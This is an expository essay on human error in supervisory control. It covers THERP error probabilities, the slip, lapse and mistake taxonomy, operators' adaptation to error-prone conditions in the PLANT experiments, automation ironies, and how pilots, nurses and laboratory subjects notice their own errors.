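# How human operators respond to error-prone situations, and what this teaches about automation design

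## What is an error-likely situation, and what kinds of error occur in it?

An error-likely situation is a work situation whose demands do not fit the abilities, limits or needs of the person in it, which makes error more likely. The term comes from human reliability analysis, a branch of safety engineering that tries to predict how often and under what conditions people will make errors in places such as nuclear power plants. The field mostly studies operators, the people who control or supervise a technical system while it runs, such as pilots, reactor operators and anaesthetists watching ventilators.

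Much of this work is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when needed. An airline pilot who receives a new altitude from air traffic control often dials it into the autopilot, then checks that the aircraft levels off correctly. The pilot enters only a few digits, but a wrong one directly changes the flight path.

The standard illustration of an error-likely situation is a toggle switch, described by Swain and Guttmann (1980) in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft for interim use and comment. Americans expect "up" to mean "on". If someone installs the switch so that "up" means "off", people will make errors, and training will not fully prevent them, because under stress people fall back on the old expectation. Another of their examples is a worker who has to read a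 seven-digit number and remember it for a few seconds while doing something else.

These cases share a poor fit between person and task. Swain and Guttmann use the term performance shaping factor for anything about the task, equipment, surroundings or person that raises or lowers the chance of error. Some of these factors are external to the worker (lighting, shift hours, the layout of a panel, the wording of a procedure) and others are internal (skill, recent practice, motivation). They list stress separately because of its importance, and note that it can arise when external demands do not match the worker's internal resources. Their glossary calls a situation error-likely when these factors are a poor match for what the worker can do and what the worker needs.

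Swain and Guttmann's definition deliberately attributes the likelihood of error to the situation. They accept that a tired or upset person makes more errors for a while, but they largely dismiss the idea of the accident-prone worker. Early studies had labelled people that way based on accident counts no higher than chance would produce, and some workers with long accident records had been exposed to more danger. Swain and Guttmann concluded that looking for bad situations is more useful than looking for bad workers.

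Alan Swain, the handbook's first author, came to the subject through work on nuclear weapons. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces the field to a 1962 symposium at which Swain, then at Sandia Laboratories, presented a way to quantify human error. He set out the basics a year later in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (1963), and he and his colleagues spent the decade collecting error data, mainly to support the reliability of weapons assembly. The method reached nuclear power in a 1975 federal reactor safety study. The final edition of the handbook, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, followed in 1983. It was meant both to supply numbers and to help readers recognise error-likely equipment, policies and written procedures so that plants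 could consider improving them.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

We can know that a situation invites error without knowing what kind of error to expect. A widely used scheme from the psychologist James Reason classifies errors by what the person meant to do. Kelly and Boring (2009) teach it alongside Swain's own scheme in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

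A slip is a right intention carried out wrongly. For example, a controller clears an aircraft to 8,000 feet, and the pilot means to enter 8,000 but enters 3,000. A lapse is a failure to remember a required action. A crew might break off its checks before takeoff to answer a radio call, resume one item too far down the list, and never set the flaps. A mistake is a wrong intention, usually formed because the person has misread the situation, and it may be carried out perfectly. Suppose two pilots feel an engine shaking, decide it is the right-hand one when it is the left, and shut down the right-hand engine, following every step of the procedure in order. Kelly and Boring also count violations, in which someone knowingly breaks a rule, and note that the motive can be heroism as well as malice.

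Swain and Guttmann sort errors differently, by what an observer would see. A person can leave out a step (an error of omission) or do it incorrectly (an error of commission), and they give separate headings to acts that nobody called for, acts out of sequence and acts at the wrong time. An engineer filling in a risk model can use these categories without guessing what the person was thinking. However, they also group quite different events together. If one pilot enters 3,000 with a stray finger and another enters it after mishearing the clearance, the autopilot receives identical keystrokes. The first pilot has slipped, and can see the error by glancing at the display, which shows a number that pilot never wanted. The display won't reveal the error to the second pilot, because it shows exactly the number he or she meant to enter.

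Jens Rasmussen, of Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, developed a companion scheme, which Kelly and Boring date to 1979, that describes how a person is controlling their behaviour at the time. Skill-based performance takes little or no conscious control once the person has formed an intention, as when a practised pilot dials in an altitude. In rule-based performance, the person recognises a familiar kind of situation and chooses the matching rule or procedure. In knowledge-based performance, the situation is new and no rule fits, so the person has to reason the problem out, slowly and with considerable effort.

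The two schemes fit together fairly well. Kelly and Boring reproduce a chart of Reason's that pairs skill-based work with inattention, rule-based work with misinterpretation, and knowledge-based work with an inaccurate mental picture. Slips and lapses therefore belong mainly to the skill-based level, where the operator intends the right thing but their attention wanders. Mistakes occur at the other two levels. The crew with the shaking engine makes a rule-based mistake if it misreads the symptoms and applies a good checklist to the wrong engine. It makes a knowledge-based mistake if no checklist covers the situation and its own theory of the fault is wrong.

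Experience therefore changes the kind of error operators make more than it eliminates error. Practice moves work towards the skill-based level, where attention is lowest. Swain and Guttmann compare a skilled operator's occasional error to a good marksman's wild shot, and think that telling such a person to be more careful is usually pointless. They would rather collect many such errors and change the conditions in which they happen.

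### How THERP turns a situation into a number

Swain's method is called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. Its basic quantity is the human error probability, which is the number of times people make a particular error divided by the number of chances they had to make it. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a driver who has a 0.01 probability of trying the car key upside down each time they start the car. If the driver starts the car three times a day, this will happen about once a month. The driver always notices and turns the key round, but the probability is still 0.01 because it includes errors that people correct.

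To use the method, an analyst breaks a job into steps and draws them as a tree that forks at each step into success and failure. For each step, the analyst looks up the nominal error probability of the closest matching task under average industrial conditions and multiplies it by a factor for stress and experience. The analyst also adjusts for dependence, the degree to which failure at one step makes failure at the next more likely. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results for the paths that end in failure.

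Take a control room operator who has to pick one control from a group of identical ones that differ only in their labels. The nominal probability of picking the wrong one is 0.003. Now put the operator in the middle of a plant upset, under moderately high stress, in a task that means reacting to the plant as it changes. For an experienced operator the handbook's factor is 5:

0.003 × 5 = 0.015

That is about one wrong control in 67 attempts. For someone with less than six months in the job, the factor is 10 and the error probability is 0.03. If the task only required following written steps, the experienced operator's factor would drop to 2.

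The same calculation can be used to estimate how much a better panel reduces error. Grouping the controls by function lowers the nominal error probability to 0.001, and drawing clear lines on the panel to trace the system that the controls belong to lowers it to 0.0005. Under the same stress, the experienced operator's chance of error is then 0.0025, a sixth of what it was, without anyone telling the operator to take more care. Direction of movement has a larger effect. An operator turns a control the wrong way with a probability of 0.0005 when the design follows expectation and 0.05 when it strongly violates expectation. High stress raises the second figure to 0.5.

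Swain and Guttmann give uncertainty bounds for each of these numbers. The 0.003 estimate ranges from 0.001 to 0.01, so the 0.015 estimate ranges from 0.005 to 0.05, and in both cases the upper bound is ten times the lower. They put the chance that the true value lies outside such bounds at only about 10%. The bounds cover differences between people and conditions as well as their own uncertainty, and they acknowledge that other analysts could propose different values.

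They had reason to be modest, because hardly anyone had recorded error probabilities in nuclear plants. They borrowed figures from weapons work, other process industries and laboratory experiments, and filled the gaps with expert judgement. They raised the 0.003 from 0.002 in an older data bank because operators in a typical plant have trouble relating controls to functions. They also based the stress factors on judgement, and they describe estimates for anything other than the best level of stress as "highly speculative". For extremely high stress, such as they would expect after a very large loss of reactor coolant, they stop multiplying and assign everyone an error probability of 0.25, with bounds from 0.03 to 0.75.

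The multiplication is also not a general law of performance. Swain and Guttmann say that nobody could yet write an equation for the joint effect of all the performance shaping factors, because many of them interact. The analyst uses explicit multipliers for stress and experience, but adjusts the estimate up or down by judgment for much of the rest. The ratios between designs are probably more reliable than the absolute figures, and Swain and Guttmann recommend using the estimates to compare designs and procedures.

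A larger gap is that the handbook has no error probability for errors of judgement, partly because too few cases were on record and partly because many errors that accident reports attributed to judgement turned out to involve a display that was hard to read or a procedure that did not fit. In Reason's terms, THERP is suited to slips and lapses and is much less useful for mistakes.

It also has only a thin account of how people respond to their own errors. For severe time pressure, Swain and Guttmann adopted a doubling rule, in which each failed attempt at a correction doubles the chance of failing again. A person who starts with a 0.2 chance of failure is therefore certain to fail after three more unsuccessful attempts. They also considered a halving rule for calmer conditions, reasoning that someone who has just made an error takes extra care, but they left it out of their analyses as speculation.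 Later in the 1980s, Nancy Morris and William Rouse ran experiments for NASA on what operators actually do when a situation becomes error-prone.

### Is "human error" only a verdict in hindsight?

Some researchers object to describing actions as errors at all. Woods and Cook argue in *Perspectives on Human Error* that to call a past action an error is to judge it after the outcome is known, using information the operator did not have. They cite experiments in which anaesthesiologists rated identical care as substandard when the patient had come to harm and as acceptable when the patient had not. In other experiments, people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated how likely that outcome had looked beforehand, even after being warned against this. Accident investigators also know the outcome when they judge an operator's actions, so they are open to similar biases.

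Official investigations had blamed a run of military aircraft accidents on pilot error. In 1947, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied the cockpits and found that the design of the displays and controls led pilots to misread instruments or operate the wrong control, especially when they were busy. Sidney Dekker, whose argument Kelly and Boring summarise, generalises this finding. He argues for a "new view", in which error is a symptom of problems in people's tools, tasks and surroundings and investigations start from it, over an "old view", in which error is the cause of accidents and investigators look for the person at fault.

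Swain would have agreed with much of this. He and Guttmann warn against equating an error with its consequences. If a coffee cup lands on the floor instead of the control panel, there has still been an error, and it is a useful signal. They also rank the ways of keeping human performance within bounds, from physical barriers, such as a plastic guard over a button, down to "forensic limits", which people define after an accident to assess blame. They say the reasoning behind forensic limits is usually circular, so the disagreement is not really about blame.

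Woods and Cook rate our ability to predict the timing and number of errors as very weak, but our ability to predict what kind of error people will make, when they do err, as often good. If they are right, the finding that identical controls make wrong selections more likely is much more reliable than the figure of 0.015. This would undermine THERP's error probabilities, but not its error types.

The hindsight objection also applies unevenly to those types. A pilot who meant 8,000 and sees 3,000 on the display knows at once that something is wrong, because the display doesn't match what the pilot intended. No accident is needed to reveal the error. The driver with the upside-down key is in the same position. A mistake is harder to notice because the action goes as intended. The crew that shut down the wrong engine sees the shutdown it ordered, and needs new evidence, or a colleague who reads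 the situation differently, to discover the error. A lapse may go unnoticed until an alarm or a checklist reveals the missing step. The best reply to Woods, Cook and Dekker is therefore that an error's type depends on what the person intended at the time, not on how the flight ended, and should still predict whether anyone catches the error, and who. The prediction cannot be strict, though. Misreading an instrument creates a false belief, which should make the error hard to notice, yet by Woods and Cook's account the pilots of 1947 often caught their misreadings, as well as their use of the wrong controls, before any harm resulted.

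## What do operators do when a situation becomes error-prone?

Operators often sense that a situation makes errors likely and change how they work before anything goes wrong. Someone facing a row of identical controls may put a finger on the label before touching the switch. A pilot who receives several clearances in quick succession may read each one back more slowly than usual. In *Human operator response to error-likely situations in complex engineering systems* (1988), Nancy Morris and William Rouse concluded from experiments for NASA that people generally respond to such situations by trying to reduce the chance of error. They had used theories of error to predict when people would go wrong, and they drew this conclusion when the results did not match.

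### The PLANT experiments

Morris and Rouse used two broad categories of error, slips (errors of action) and mistakes (errors of intention), and identified conditions in which each might occur. Theories such as Reason's and Rasmussen's suggest that slips are likely when people do practised work while thinking about something else, and that mistakes are likely when the situation is unfamiliar or easy to misread.

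They also hypothesized that workload, the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and time, may act as a catalyst for error. If so, being busy does little harm in a well-designed cockpit but brings out the errors that a bad design makes likely. THERP includes a similar assumption, since it multiplies the basic chance of error by a stress factor. With a factor of 5, the chance of turning a control the wrong way rises from 0.0005 to 0.0025 if the design follows expectation, and from 0.05 to 0.25 if it violates expectation. The same stress therefore adds a hundred times as many errors to the second design.

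Morris and Rouse used PLANT (Production Levels and Network Troubleshooting) to study how people respond to such conditions. Morris, Rouse and Fath (1985), in *PLANT*, had introduced it as a computer-based task in which people control a changing system and diagnose, repair and compensate for its failures. As Jelsma and Bijlstra (1990) describe it in *Process*, subjects supervise the flow of fluid through a series of tanks connected by valves. They try to make as much as possible of an unspecified product while valves malfunction and other faults occur. If a valve sticks half shut, for example, fluid backs up in the tank before it and the tank after it runs low. The subject must notice the change, work out which valve caused it, and keep the rest of the system producing in the meantime.

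PLANT is deliberately much simpler than a real control room. Morris and her colleagues noted, and Jelsma and Bijlstra repeat, that realistic simulators are expensive to run, require long training, and can often be used only by a plant's actual operators, who are few and whose prior knowledge the experimenter can do little to control. Morris and her colleagues argued that a simple task can still have "psychological fidelity", meaning that it poses the kinds of problems people meet in controlling a real system, even if it looks nothing like one. But they saw such tasks mainly as a filter, to be followed by more realistic studies. Subjects in PLANT also risk only lost production, so the task can show that people take precautions, but not reliably how many they would take in a reactor.

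In Morris and Rouse's two 1988 experiments, subjects controlled PLANT under various conditions and periodically rated their mental effort. The results were complex and inconsistent with the predictions. Morris and Rouse's general conclusions were that people respond to conditions in which errors might be expected by trying to make errors less likely, and that adaptation to conditions strongly influences behaviour in "discretionary situations", where people can choose how to do the task. PLANT leaves much to the subject's choice. For example, someone told to maximise production can push for output or spend time looking for the next fault, and different people may reasonably balance the two differently.

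These conclusions explain the results after the fact, so they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. The original predictions might have failed simply because the conditions were too mild to produce many extra errors, or because the theories were wrong about where slips and mistakes occur. A stricter test would predict the precaution itself and record it separately from the errors, for example by counting how often subjects recheck a tank when two valves are easy to confuse. The effort ratings offer some help, and Morris and Rouse also examined subjects' explanations for why their ratings changed, but a high rating could come from struggling with a hard task or from deciding to be careful.

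### What adaptation does to an error probability

When an analyst multiplies an error probability by a factor for stress, the calculation has no separate term for what the operator does about the stress. Take the operator choosing among identical controls, whose chance of error THERP raises from 0.003 to 0.015 under moderately high stress. Now suppose that this operator knows the controls are easy to confuse and starts reading each label aloud before acting, and that this prevents four out of five wrong selections:

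0.015 × 0.2 = 0.003

The error probability is now back to its original value. (The four in five is invented for illustration.) An experimenter who counted only wrong selections would find the same rate in calm and stressful conditions, and might conclude that stress has no effect. If a manager then sped up the work so that operators had no time to read labels, the rate would rise to 0.015 again.

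Precautions also take time and attention, which can cause errors elsewhere. Reading a label aloud takes a few seconds, during which the operator isn't watching the rest of the plant. The net change in errors is therefore the errors the condition adds, minus those the precaution prevents, plus those the precaution causes elsewhere. An analyst who looks at one step of one task will see only part of that change.

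A stress multiplier measured on people who are free to slow down already includes the effect of their precautions, so applying it to a job with no time for precautions will give too low an estimate of error. Swain and Guttmann's stress factors came from judgement, so it is hard to say how much operator care they assume. Even their halving rule, which they left unused, assumed that people take extra care only after an error. Morris and Rouse's finding suggests that this care can begin before any error has occurred.

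Operators may be more careful with a confusing panel than with a clear one, which would make their error rates on the two panels differ less than we would expect from the designs alone. The confusing panel would still be worse, because operators need more attention to get the same result and have less left for an emergency. An engineer who compares only error rates could wrongly decide that redesigning the panel isn't worth the money.

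### Adaptation in cockpits and control rooms

Operators' adaptations do not necessarily offset a heavy workload. In *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors*, Ruffell Smith (1979) had crews fly a complete simulated airline mission at two levels of workload, and recorded their actions, their heart rates and the aircraft's behaviour. Crews made more errors on average when workload was higher, despite any adaptations they made.

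But crews differed widely in how many errors they made, how long they took over decisions and the order in which they made them. These differences seemed related to how well the captain managed the resources available on the flight deck, which fits Morris and Rouse's emphasis on discretion fairly well. Under the same workload, one captain may hand over the radio, ask for a check or put off a task that can wait, while another does none of these things. A single multiplier for high workload would describe the average crew and miss this variation. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because Ruffell Smith observed how captains managed their crews rather than assigning them to manage well or badly.

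Ruffell Smith also found that the increase in errors was correlated with vigilance times and the number of days since the last flight, but not with the rise in heart rate. This physical sign of strain was therefore a poor guide to how many errors a crew would make.

The British psychologist Robert Hockey later gave an account of effort under load that would help explain this. On his account, people whose task gets harder can either put in more effort to keep their performance up, which strains them, or keep their effort steady and accept worse performance. They tend to protect the main goal, so the damage often appears elsewhere. They may neglect secondary tasks, switch to a simpler method that relies less on memory, or take short cuts afterwards because they are tired. For example, a busy air traffic controller might stop working out the most direct route for each aircraft and send them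 all along a standard one. The aircraft stay safely apart but burn more fuel. Someone who measured only the separation between aircraft would conclude that the extra traffic had done no harm.

René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher, differs from Morris and Rouse on what operators are trying to achieve. In his view, experts do not try to prevent every error, because doing so would use up attention they need to stay in control of the situation. They manage their own risk by choosing plans they know they can carry out and leaving alone small errors they expect to be able to fix later. On this view, an overloaded pilot might make more small slips and let them stand, while taking great care over the few actions that could endanger the flight.

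If Amalberti is right, a rise in errors under load doesn't show that adaptation has failed. Ruffell Smith's average error count could have risen because crews were no longer coping, or because they were sensibly ignoring errors that did not matter. To tell which, we would need to know how serious the additional errors were and whether crews protected the critical actions. Researchers most often compare total error counts, which don't include this information.

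Operators with automatic help can also choose how much of the work to leave to the machine. In 1972 Wallace Sinaiko observed that operators left most of the task assignment to the computer when the load was light, but overrode it much more often when the load was heavy. A designer who installs a computer to relieve people at the busiest moments would expect the opposite. One plausible explanation is that operators wanted to control the outcome themselves when more was at stake. If so, overriding the computer was an attempt to reduce error, of the kind Morris and Rouse describe.

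Operators who respond to the risk of error by checking a computer's decisions may make performance worse. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites a study by Ephrath in which the whole system performed worse with computer aid than without it, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Checking can seem prudent but leave operators with less attention to spare, and it has less benefit if the computer was already reliable.

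Bainbridge also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She relates this to the importance of skill, since a skilled operator knows he can take over if he has to. She gives another example of voluntary preparation from manually controlled plants, where operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. By building up a picture of the process before any error or alarm has occurred, they make a later error less likely.

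A designer can make this kind of adaptation easier or harder. In a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues (1979), operators of highly controllable processes reported less stress and workload. Operators reported more of both when the process changed fast and they often needed to do things they could not do directly on the interface. Bainbridge, whose summary I use here, warns that she is greatly simplifying the study. These findings are correlations, and they concern how operators felt, not how many errors they made. But they are roughly what we would expect if people cope with difficult conditions by adjusting how they work, since a fast process with an awkward interface leaves little room for adjustment.

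### Where adaptation fails

Operators can take precautions only against dangers they can detect, and automation sometimes hides the signs. Bainbridge explains that an automatic controller can camouflage a failure by correcting for its effects, so that no trend is apparent until the process is beyond control. For example, if a tank leaks slowly, a controller that keeps its level constant opens the inlet valve further as fluid escapes, and the operator sees a steady level. Once the valve is fully open, the level starts to fall and the controller can no longer stop it. The operator therefore has no reason to be careful while it would still help. Bainbridge's remedy is for the automatic system to monitor unusual movements as well, which here would mean raising an alarm when the valve opens further than normal.

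In the cockpit, another task often keeps pilots from noticing a danger. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) analysed incidents reported to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database. It found that a large percentage of the lapses came from inattention, either because something in the cockpit had distracted the pilot or because several tasks competed for attention. This complicates the idea that people respond to error-prone conditions by taking more care, since the condition that makes a lapse likely also makes the pilot less likely to guard against it. For example, a pilot who is busy with a radio call has less attention available for noticing that the call has interrupted a checklist.

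People discovered most of the lapses in Alexander's sample incidentally, during routine checks of the aircraft's settings or performance. Routine checks have an advantage over deliberate precautions here, because pilots do them whether or not anything feels wrong. Many of the mistakes began when pilots and air traffic controllers misunderstood each other about clearances and intentions. Both sides may then believe that they agree, so neither has a reason to be more careful than usual. People seldom report an error that they corrected at once, so the sample over-represents errors that the pilot missed at first. It therefore shows which errors precautions fail to stop, but not how often precautions succeed.

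Even operators who know that something is wrong may not know enough to respond well. Van Eekhout and Rouse (1981) studied the errors that engineer officers made as they tried to detect, diagnose and compensate for failures in a simulator of a ship's engine control room. Errors in identifying the failure were closely related to gaps in the officers' knowledge of how the engine systems and their automatic controllers worked. Officers who misidentify a failure will respond to the wrong problem, however carefully they work. In the previous section's terms, extra care protects against slips much better than against mistakes.

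An earlier experiment with PLANT gives reason to doubt that teaching operators more about how the system works would solve the problem. In *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, Morris and Rouse (1985) gave four groups minimal instructions. One group received nothing more, one also learned procedures for operating the system, one also learned the principles that govern how its parts affect each other, and one learned both. A written test afterwards confirmed that the groups differed in what they knew, but the instruction had no effect on how much they produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures. However, the groups that learned procedures controlled the system more stably.

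This seems to conflict with the engine-room study, where knowledge and correct identification went together. The difference may be partly because Van Eekhout and Rouse observed existing differences among working officers, while Morris and Rouse created theirs through instruction. Officers who understood the automatic controllers may also have had more experience with failures, which may have been what helped. Bainbridge's argument could reconcile the results. She argues that useful knowledge of a process develops only through using it and getting feedback, and that people who learn theory in a classroom without suitable practice will not understand or remember much of it. Morris (1983) gave compatible advice in *Human Problem Solving in Process Control*, the doctoral dissertation behind the PLANT instruction experiment. She recommended developing good procedures, including theory in training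 only judiciously, giving operators experience with the real or simulated process, and helping them use the knowledge they already have.

Operators also need time to adapt. The operators who arrive half an hour early can build their picture of the process because nobody needs them to act yet. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic controller doesn't have that time and, as Bainbridge points out, can act quickly only on minimal information. Swain and Guttmann's doubling rule covers the extreme case, in which an operator's own failed corrections make the situation worse.

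Some failures of adaptation come from the operator's own way of coping. Neville Moray and I. Rotenberg (1989) tracked people's eye movements as they managed faults in a simulated plant, and found that people dealing with one fault tended to stay fixed on it while another developed elsewhere. Later researchers often call this cognitive lockup. Diagnosing a fault means keeping several readings and possible causes in mind, and a person who breaks off to look at another part of the plant may lose track of them. Finishing with one fault before starting on the next is therefore a sensible way to avoid lapses if the next one can wait, but the operator usually has to look at the second fault to find out whether it can.

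## How many of their own errors do people notice, and how?

Precautions don't stop every error, so safety also depends on whether people notice the errors they make. In two laboratory studies, people noticed 69% and 86% of their own errors. In a set of airline incident reports, the pilot who made the error noticed it in only about a quarter of cases. These figures conflict less than they seem to, mainly because pilots seldom report an error they have already corrected.

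Alexander divides error detection into three parts: feedback about the action or its result, an expected result, and a comparison between the two. When the pilot enters 3,000 feet instead of 8,000, the display provides the feedback, the intended 8,000 is the expected result, and the pilot compares them by glancing at the display. If the pilot doesn't look, the error goes unnoticed even though the feedback and the expected result are both available.

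Slips are the easiest errors to notice because the person already has the right result in mind. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, point out that people can often catch a slip from the action itself, as when a typist knows without looking at the screen that a finger has hit the wrong key. People can notice a mistake only from its outcome, and they may miss it even then if their expectations come from the same wrong belief as their plan.

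A lapse usually produces no feedback, because the person has done nothing whose result they could check. Something has to bring the intention back to mind, such as a vague sense of having left something unfinished. Blavier and colleagues add that people who wonder whether they have done something tend to look for its result instead of searching their memory, for example by tasting their coffee to find out whether they put sugar in it. This works only if the result is easy to check.

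### Laboratory and diary studies

Carl Martin Allwood (1984) asked 16 people to think aloud while they solved two statistical problems, so that he could tell when they noticed an error. By Alexander's account, they noticed 69% of their errors, including 87% of execution errors, which correspond to slips, but only 52% of errors in choosing a solution method, which correspond to mistakes. Execution errors made up 62% of the total and method errors 21%. If those shares refer to all the errors people made, they caught only about a quarter of the rest, which were mostly skipped steps and errors in higher-level mathematics. This fits the idea that omissions are hard to notice.

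Allwood also recorded how people noticed their errors. Sometimes they suddenly recognised an error, sometimes a result looked odd and they became suspicious without knowing what was wrong, and sometimes they ran a routine check without suspecting anything. People caught 64% of the execution errors but only 23% of the method errors through sudden recognition. They caught about a quarter of each type through suspicion, and 2% of execution errors and 5% of method errors through routine checks.

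The overall rate varies even between similar tasks. In an earlier experiment, Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, found that people noticed only 25 of 56 errors, or 45%. The most common clue was an extreme result. Someone who calculates an average adult height of 17 metres will look for the error, but someone who gets 1.6 metres instead of 1.7 probably won't. Allwood and Montgomery also told some people to check each step after finishing it, which eliminated nine errors. Checking can therefore help in this kind of task, although Allwood's later subjects caught few errors by checking without being told to.

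Antonio Rizzo and colleagues (1987) studied 16 people who thought aloud while using a computer database. The participants made 1,277 errors and noticed 1,097 of them, or 86%. In one condition, task complexity varied over four sessions. In the other, people looked for a different item each session, always in the same record. Alexander gives the results by type of error, shown here with the varied-complexity condition first.

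| How people noticed | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden recognition | 72% / 82% | 42% / 82% | 15% / 29% |
| Suspicion about a result | 4% / 4% | 35% / 10% | 57% / 37% |
| Routine check | 7% / 5% | 9% / 3% | 10% / 2% |
| Not noticed | 16% / 5% | 14% / 6% | 18% / 32% |

These results support the theory less strongly than expected. When complexity varied, people missed almost the same share of slips and lapses (16%) as of knowledge-based mistakes (18%). Knowledge-based mistakes were much harder to notice only in the same-record condition. The way people noticed their errors differed more consistently. They usually recognised slips and lapses at once, whereas a wrong-looking result alerted them to most of the knowledge-based mistakes they caught. The table groups lapses with slips, which could hide a low detection rate for lapses.

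Rizzo and colleagues explained that people missed some slips because working out what to do left them less attention for watching how they did it. People got better at noticing errors with practice, as they learned to use the feedback and formed more specific intentions. A wrong answer is easier to spot when someone is looking for "the third entry under March" than when they are looking for "something about sales".

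In both experiments, people worked in quiet conditions on one task at a time, mostly without time pressure. Thinking aloud may also have helped them notice their errors. To find out how people notice errors in ordinary life, Abigail Sellen (1990) asked 75 people to write down all the errors they made during the day and how they had discovered them. Her later article, *Detection of Everyday Errors*, reports that they recorded nearly 600 slips and mistakes.

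As Alexander reports the figures, the diarists discovered 39.5% of the errors from the outcome of an action and 11.2% from the action itself. Another person pointed out 15.6%. Limiting functions, which are physical or software constraints that stop a wrong action, revealed 7.6%. For example, someone who tries to open the wrong door finds that the key won't turn. The remaining 26.2% were lapses. Sellen treated these separately because people discovered them by remembering or being reminded, which she considered a fundamentally different process. Outcomes revealed just over half of the errors that weren't lapses.

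A diary can't include an error that its writer never learned about, so Sellen's results describe how people notice errors but not what share of errors they notice. The same limit applies to *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals*. Its 189 volunteers recorded an average of 6.4 slips in a week, but they must have made more.

People also correct some errors so early that they can't write them down. Blavier and colleagues describe experiments in which people had to choose quickly between two responses. Sometimes the arm muscle for the wrong response tensed slightly before the person made the right one. These partial errors were ten times as common as completed errors. The person may not have been aware of them, so it isn't clear that they count as noticed errors. But including them would raise the rate of self-correction above 90%, so any such rate depends heavily on how early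 a wrong movement counts as an error.

### Why airline reports give a much lower figure

Alexander reviewed 1,091 Aviation Safety Reporting System reports from commercial passenger flights. She kept the 245 in which a flight crew member described their own crew's error and how someone discovered it. Two researchers classified each report independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

The reports identified who noticed the error in 224 cases. Air traffic control noticed 118 (52.7%), the pilot who had made the error noticed 54 (24%), the other pilot noticed 42 (19%), and ground staff such as dispatchers noticed 10 (4.5%). Elsewhere in the study, Alexander breaks down 218 errors into slips, lapses and mistakes, of which the pilot responsible noticed 45 (21%). The general picture is the same in both counts, but the figures for particular types of error are based on small numbers.

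The rules of the reporting system help to explain why pilots seldom report errors they corrected at once. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can, with some limits, avoid a penalty for it. Pilots therefore have a strong incentive to file a report when a controller has seen their aircraft pass its assigned altitude, but almost none when they correct a wrong entry two seconds later. Alexander makes this point about her own results, and warns that they don't show that controllers are the most efficient at detecting errors. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) cite Jens Rasmussen's more general observation that counts of human error in incident reports are really counts of errors that people did not catch and correct in time.

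Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose pilots make 1,000 errors and, like the people in the database experiment, catch 86% of them. They catch these 860 immediately and report none of them. Suppose the other 140 are all reported, and the pilots themselves eventually notice 24% of these, or about 34. The pilots have then noticed 894 of their 1,000 errors, or 89%, while the rate in the incident reports is 24%. We can't calculate the real rate this way, because nobody knows how many errors the pilots made in total.

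A hospital study by Barker (1962), which Alexander also reviews, suggests how few errors people report. An observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses. This extrapolates to about 51,000 errors in a full year, but staff had filed only 36 reports.

Barker's study also gives reason to doubt that people at work notice as many of their errors as people in laboratories do. The nurses noticed none of the 93 errors, including eight made by one nurse. But Barker's categories covered wrong doses that patients received and doses they missed, so picking up the wrong drug and putting it back would not have counted as an error. More than a third of the errors were omissions. Feedback was also poor, because the nurses worked from medication cards and did not compare them again with the physician's original order. When a patient reacted badly, staff attributed the reaction to the illness.

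Selective reporting is probably not the only reason for the low figure in aviation. Pilots get most of their targets from controllers, so when a pilot mishears a clearance, the controller still knows the correct one and can see that the aircraft isn't following it. The controller may also point out the error before the pilot's next routine check. The 24% is therefore the share of errors that pilots noticed first, which could be lower than the share they would have noticed eventually.

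Pilots also have more competing demands on their attention than people solving statistical problems. Inattention contributed to 89% of the lapses and 80% of the slips in Alexander's sample, but only 39% of the mistakes. The pilot had been interrupted in 20 of the skill-based errors, all of them lapses.

Pilots noticed 6 of their 43 slips (14%), 22 of their 85 lapses (26%) and 17 of their 90 mistakes (19%). These differences were not statistically significant, though we might expect pilots to catch a larger share of their slips if slips are easier to notice. Selective reporting could explain this too. Pilots may correct most slips so quickly that only the unusual ones, where nobody looked at the display, lead to a report. Slips made up only 20% of the errors in the sample, which fits this explanation. But selective reporting could explain almost any pattern in these data, so they don't test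 the theory very well.

Unexpectedly, pilots noticed 12 of their own 24 knowledge-based errors but only 3 of their 29 rule-based ones. Alexander suggests that pilots solving an unfamiliar problem feel unsure and look for signs of whether their solution worked, while pilots applying a familiar rule feel confident and don't. In one of her examples, a captain waited for the automatic height callouts before raising the aircraft's nose to land. He did not know that the callouts stop if the aircraft descends too fast, and it landed very hard. The numbers are small, but the explanation fits the database experiment, where people caught their knowledge-based mistakes mainly through suspicion.

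### Wrong diagnoses and Three Mile Island

Control room operators sometimes hold on to a wrong diagnosis even when a problem develops over hours and gives them plenty of feedback. In David Woods's 1984 study of simulated nuclear emergencies, as Blavier and colleagues summarise it, operators easily noticed their errors of execution, but it took an outsider to identify errors of diagnosis. Woods and others later combined several studies of simulated and actual nuclear emergencies. According to Woods and colleagues, they found that wrong assessments of the plant were corrected mainly by other crew members who came to the situation with a fresh view.

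Blavier and colleagues cite experiments by Doireau and others in which observers spotted an operator's mistakes more easily than the operator's slips, whereas people usually catch their own slips more easily. An observer can't feel the operator's finger hit the wrong key, but may not share the belief that led to a wrong plan.

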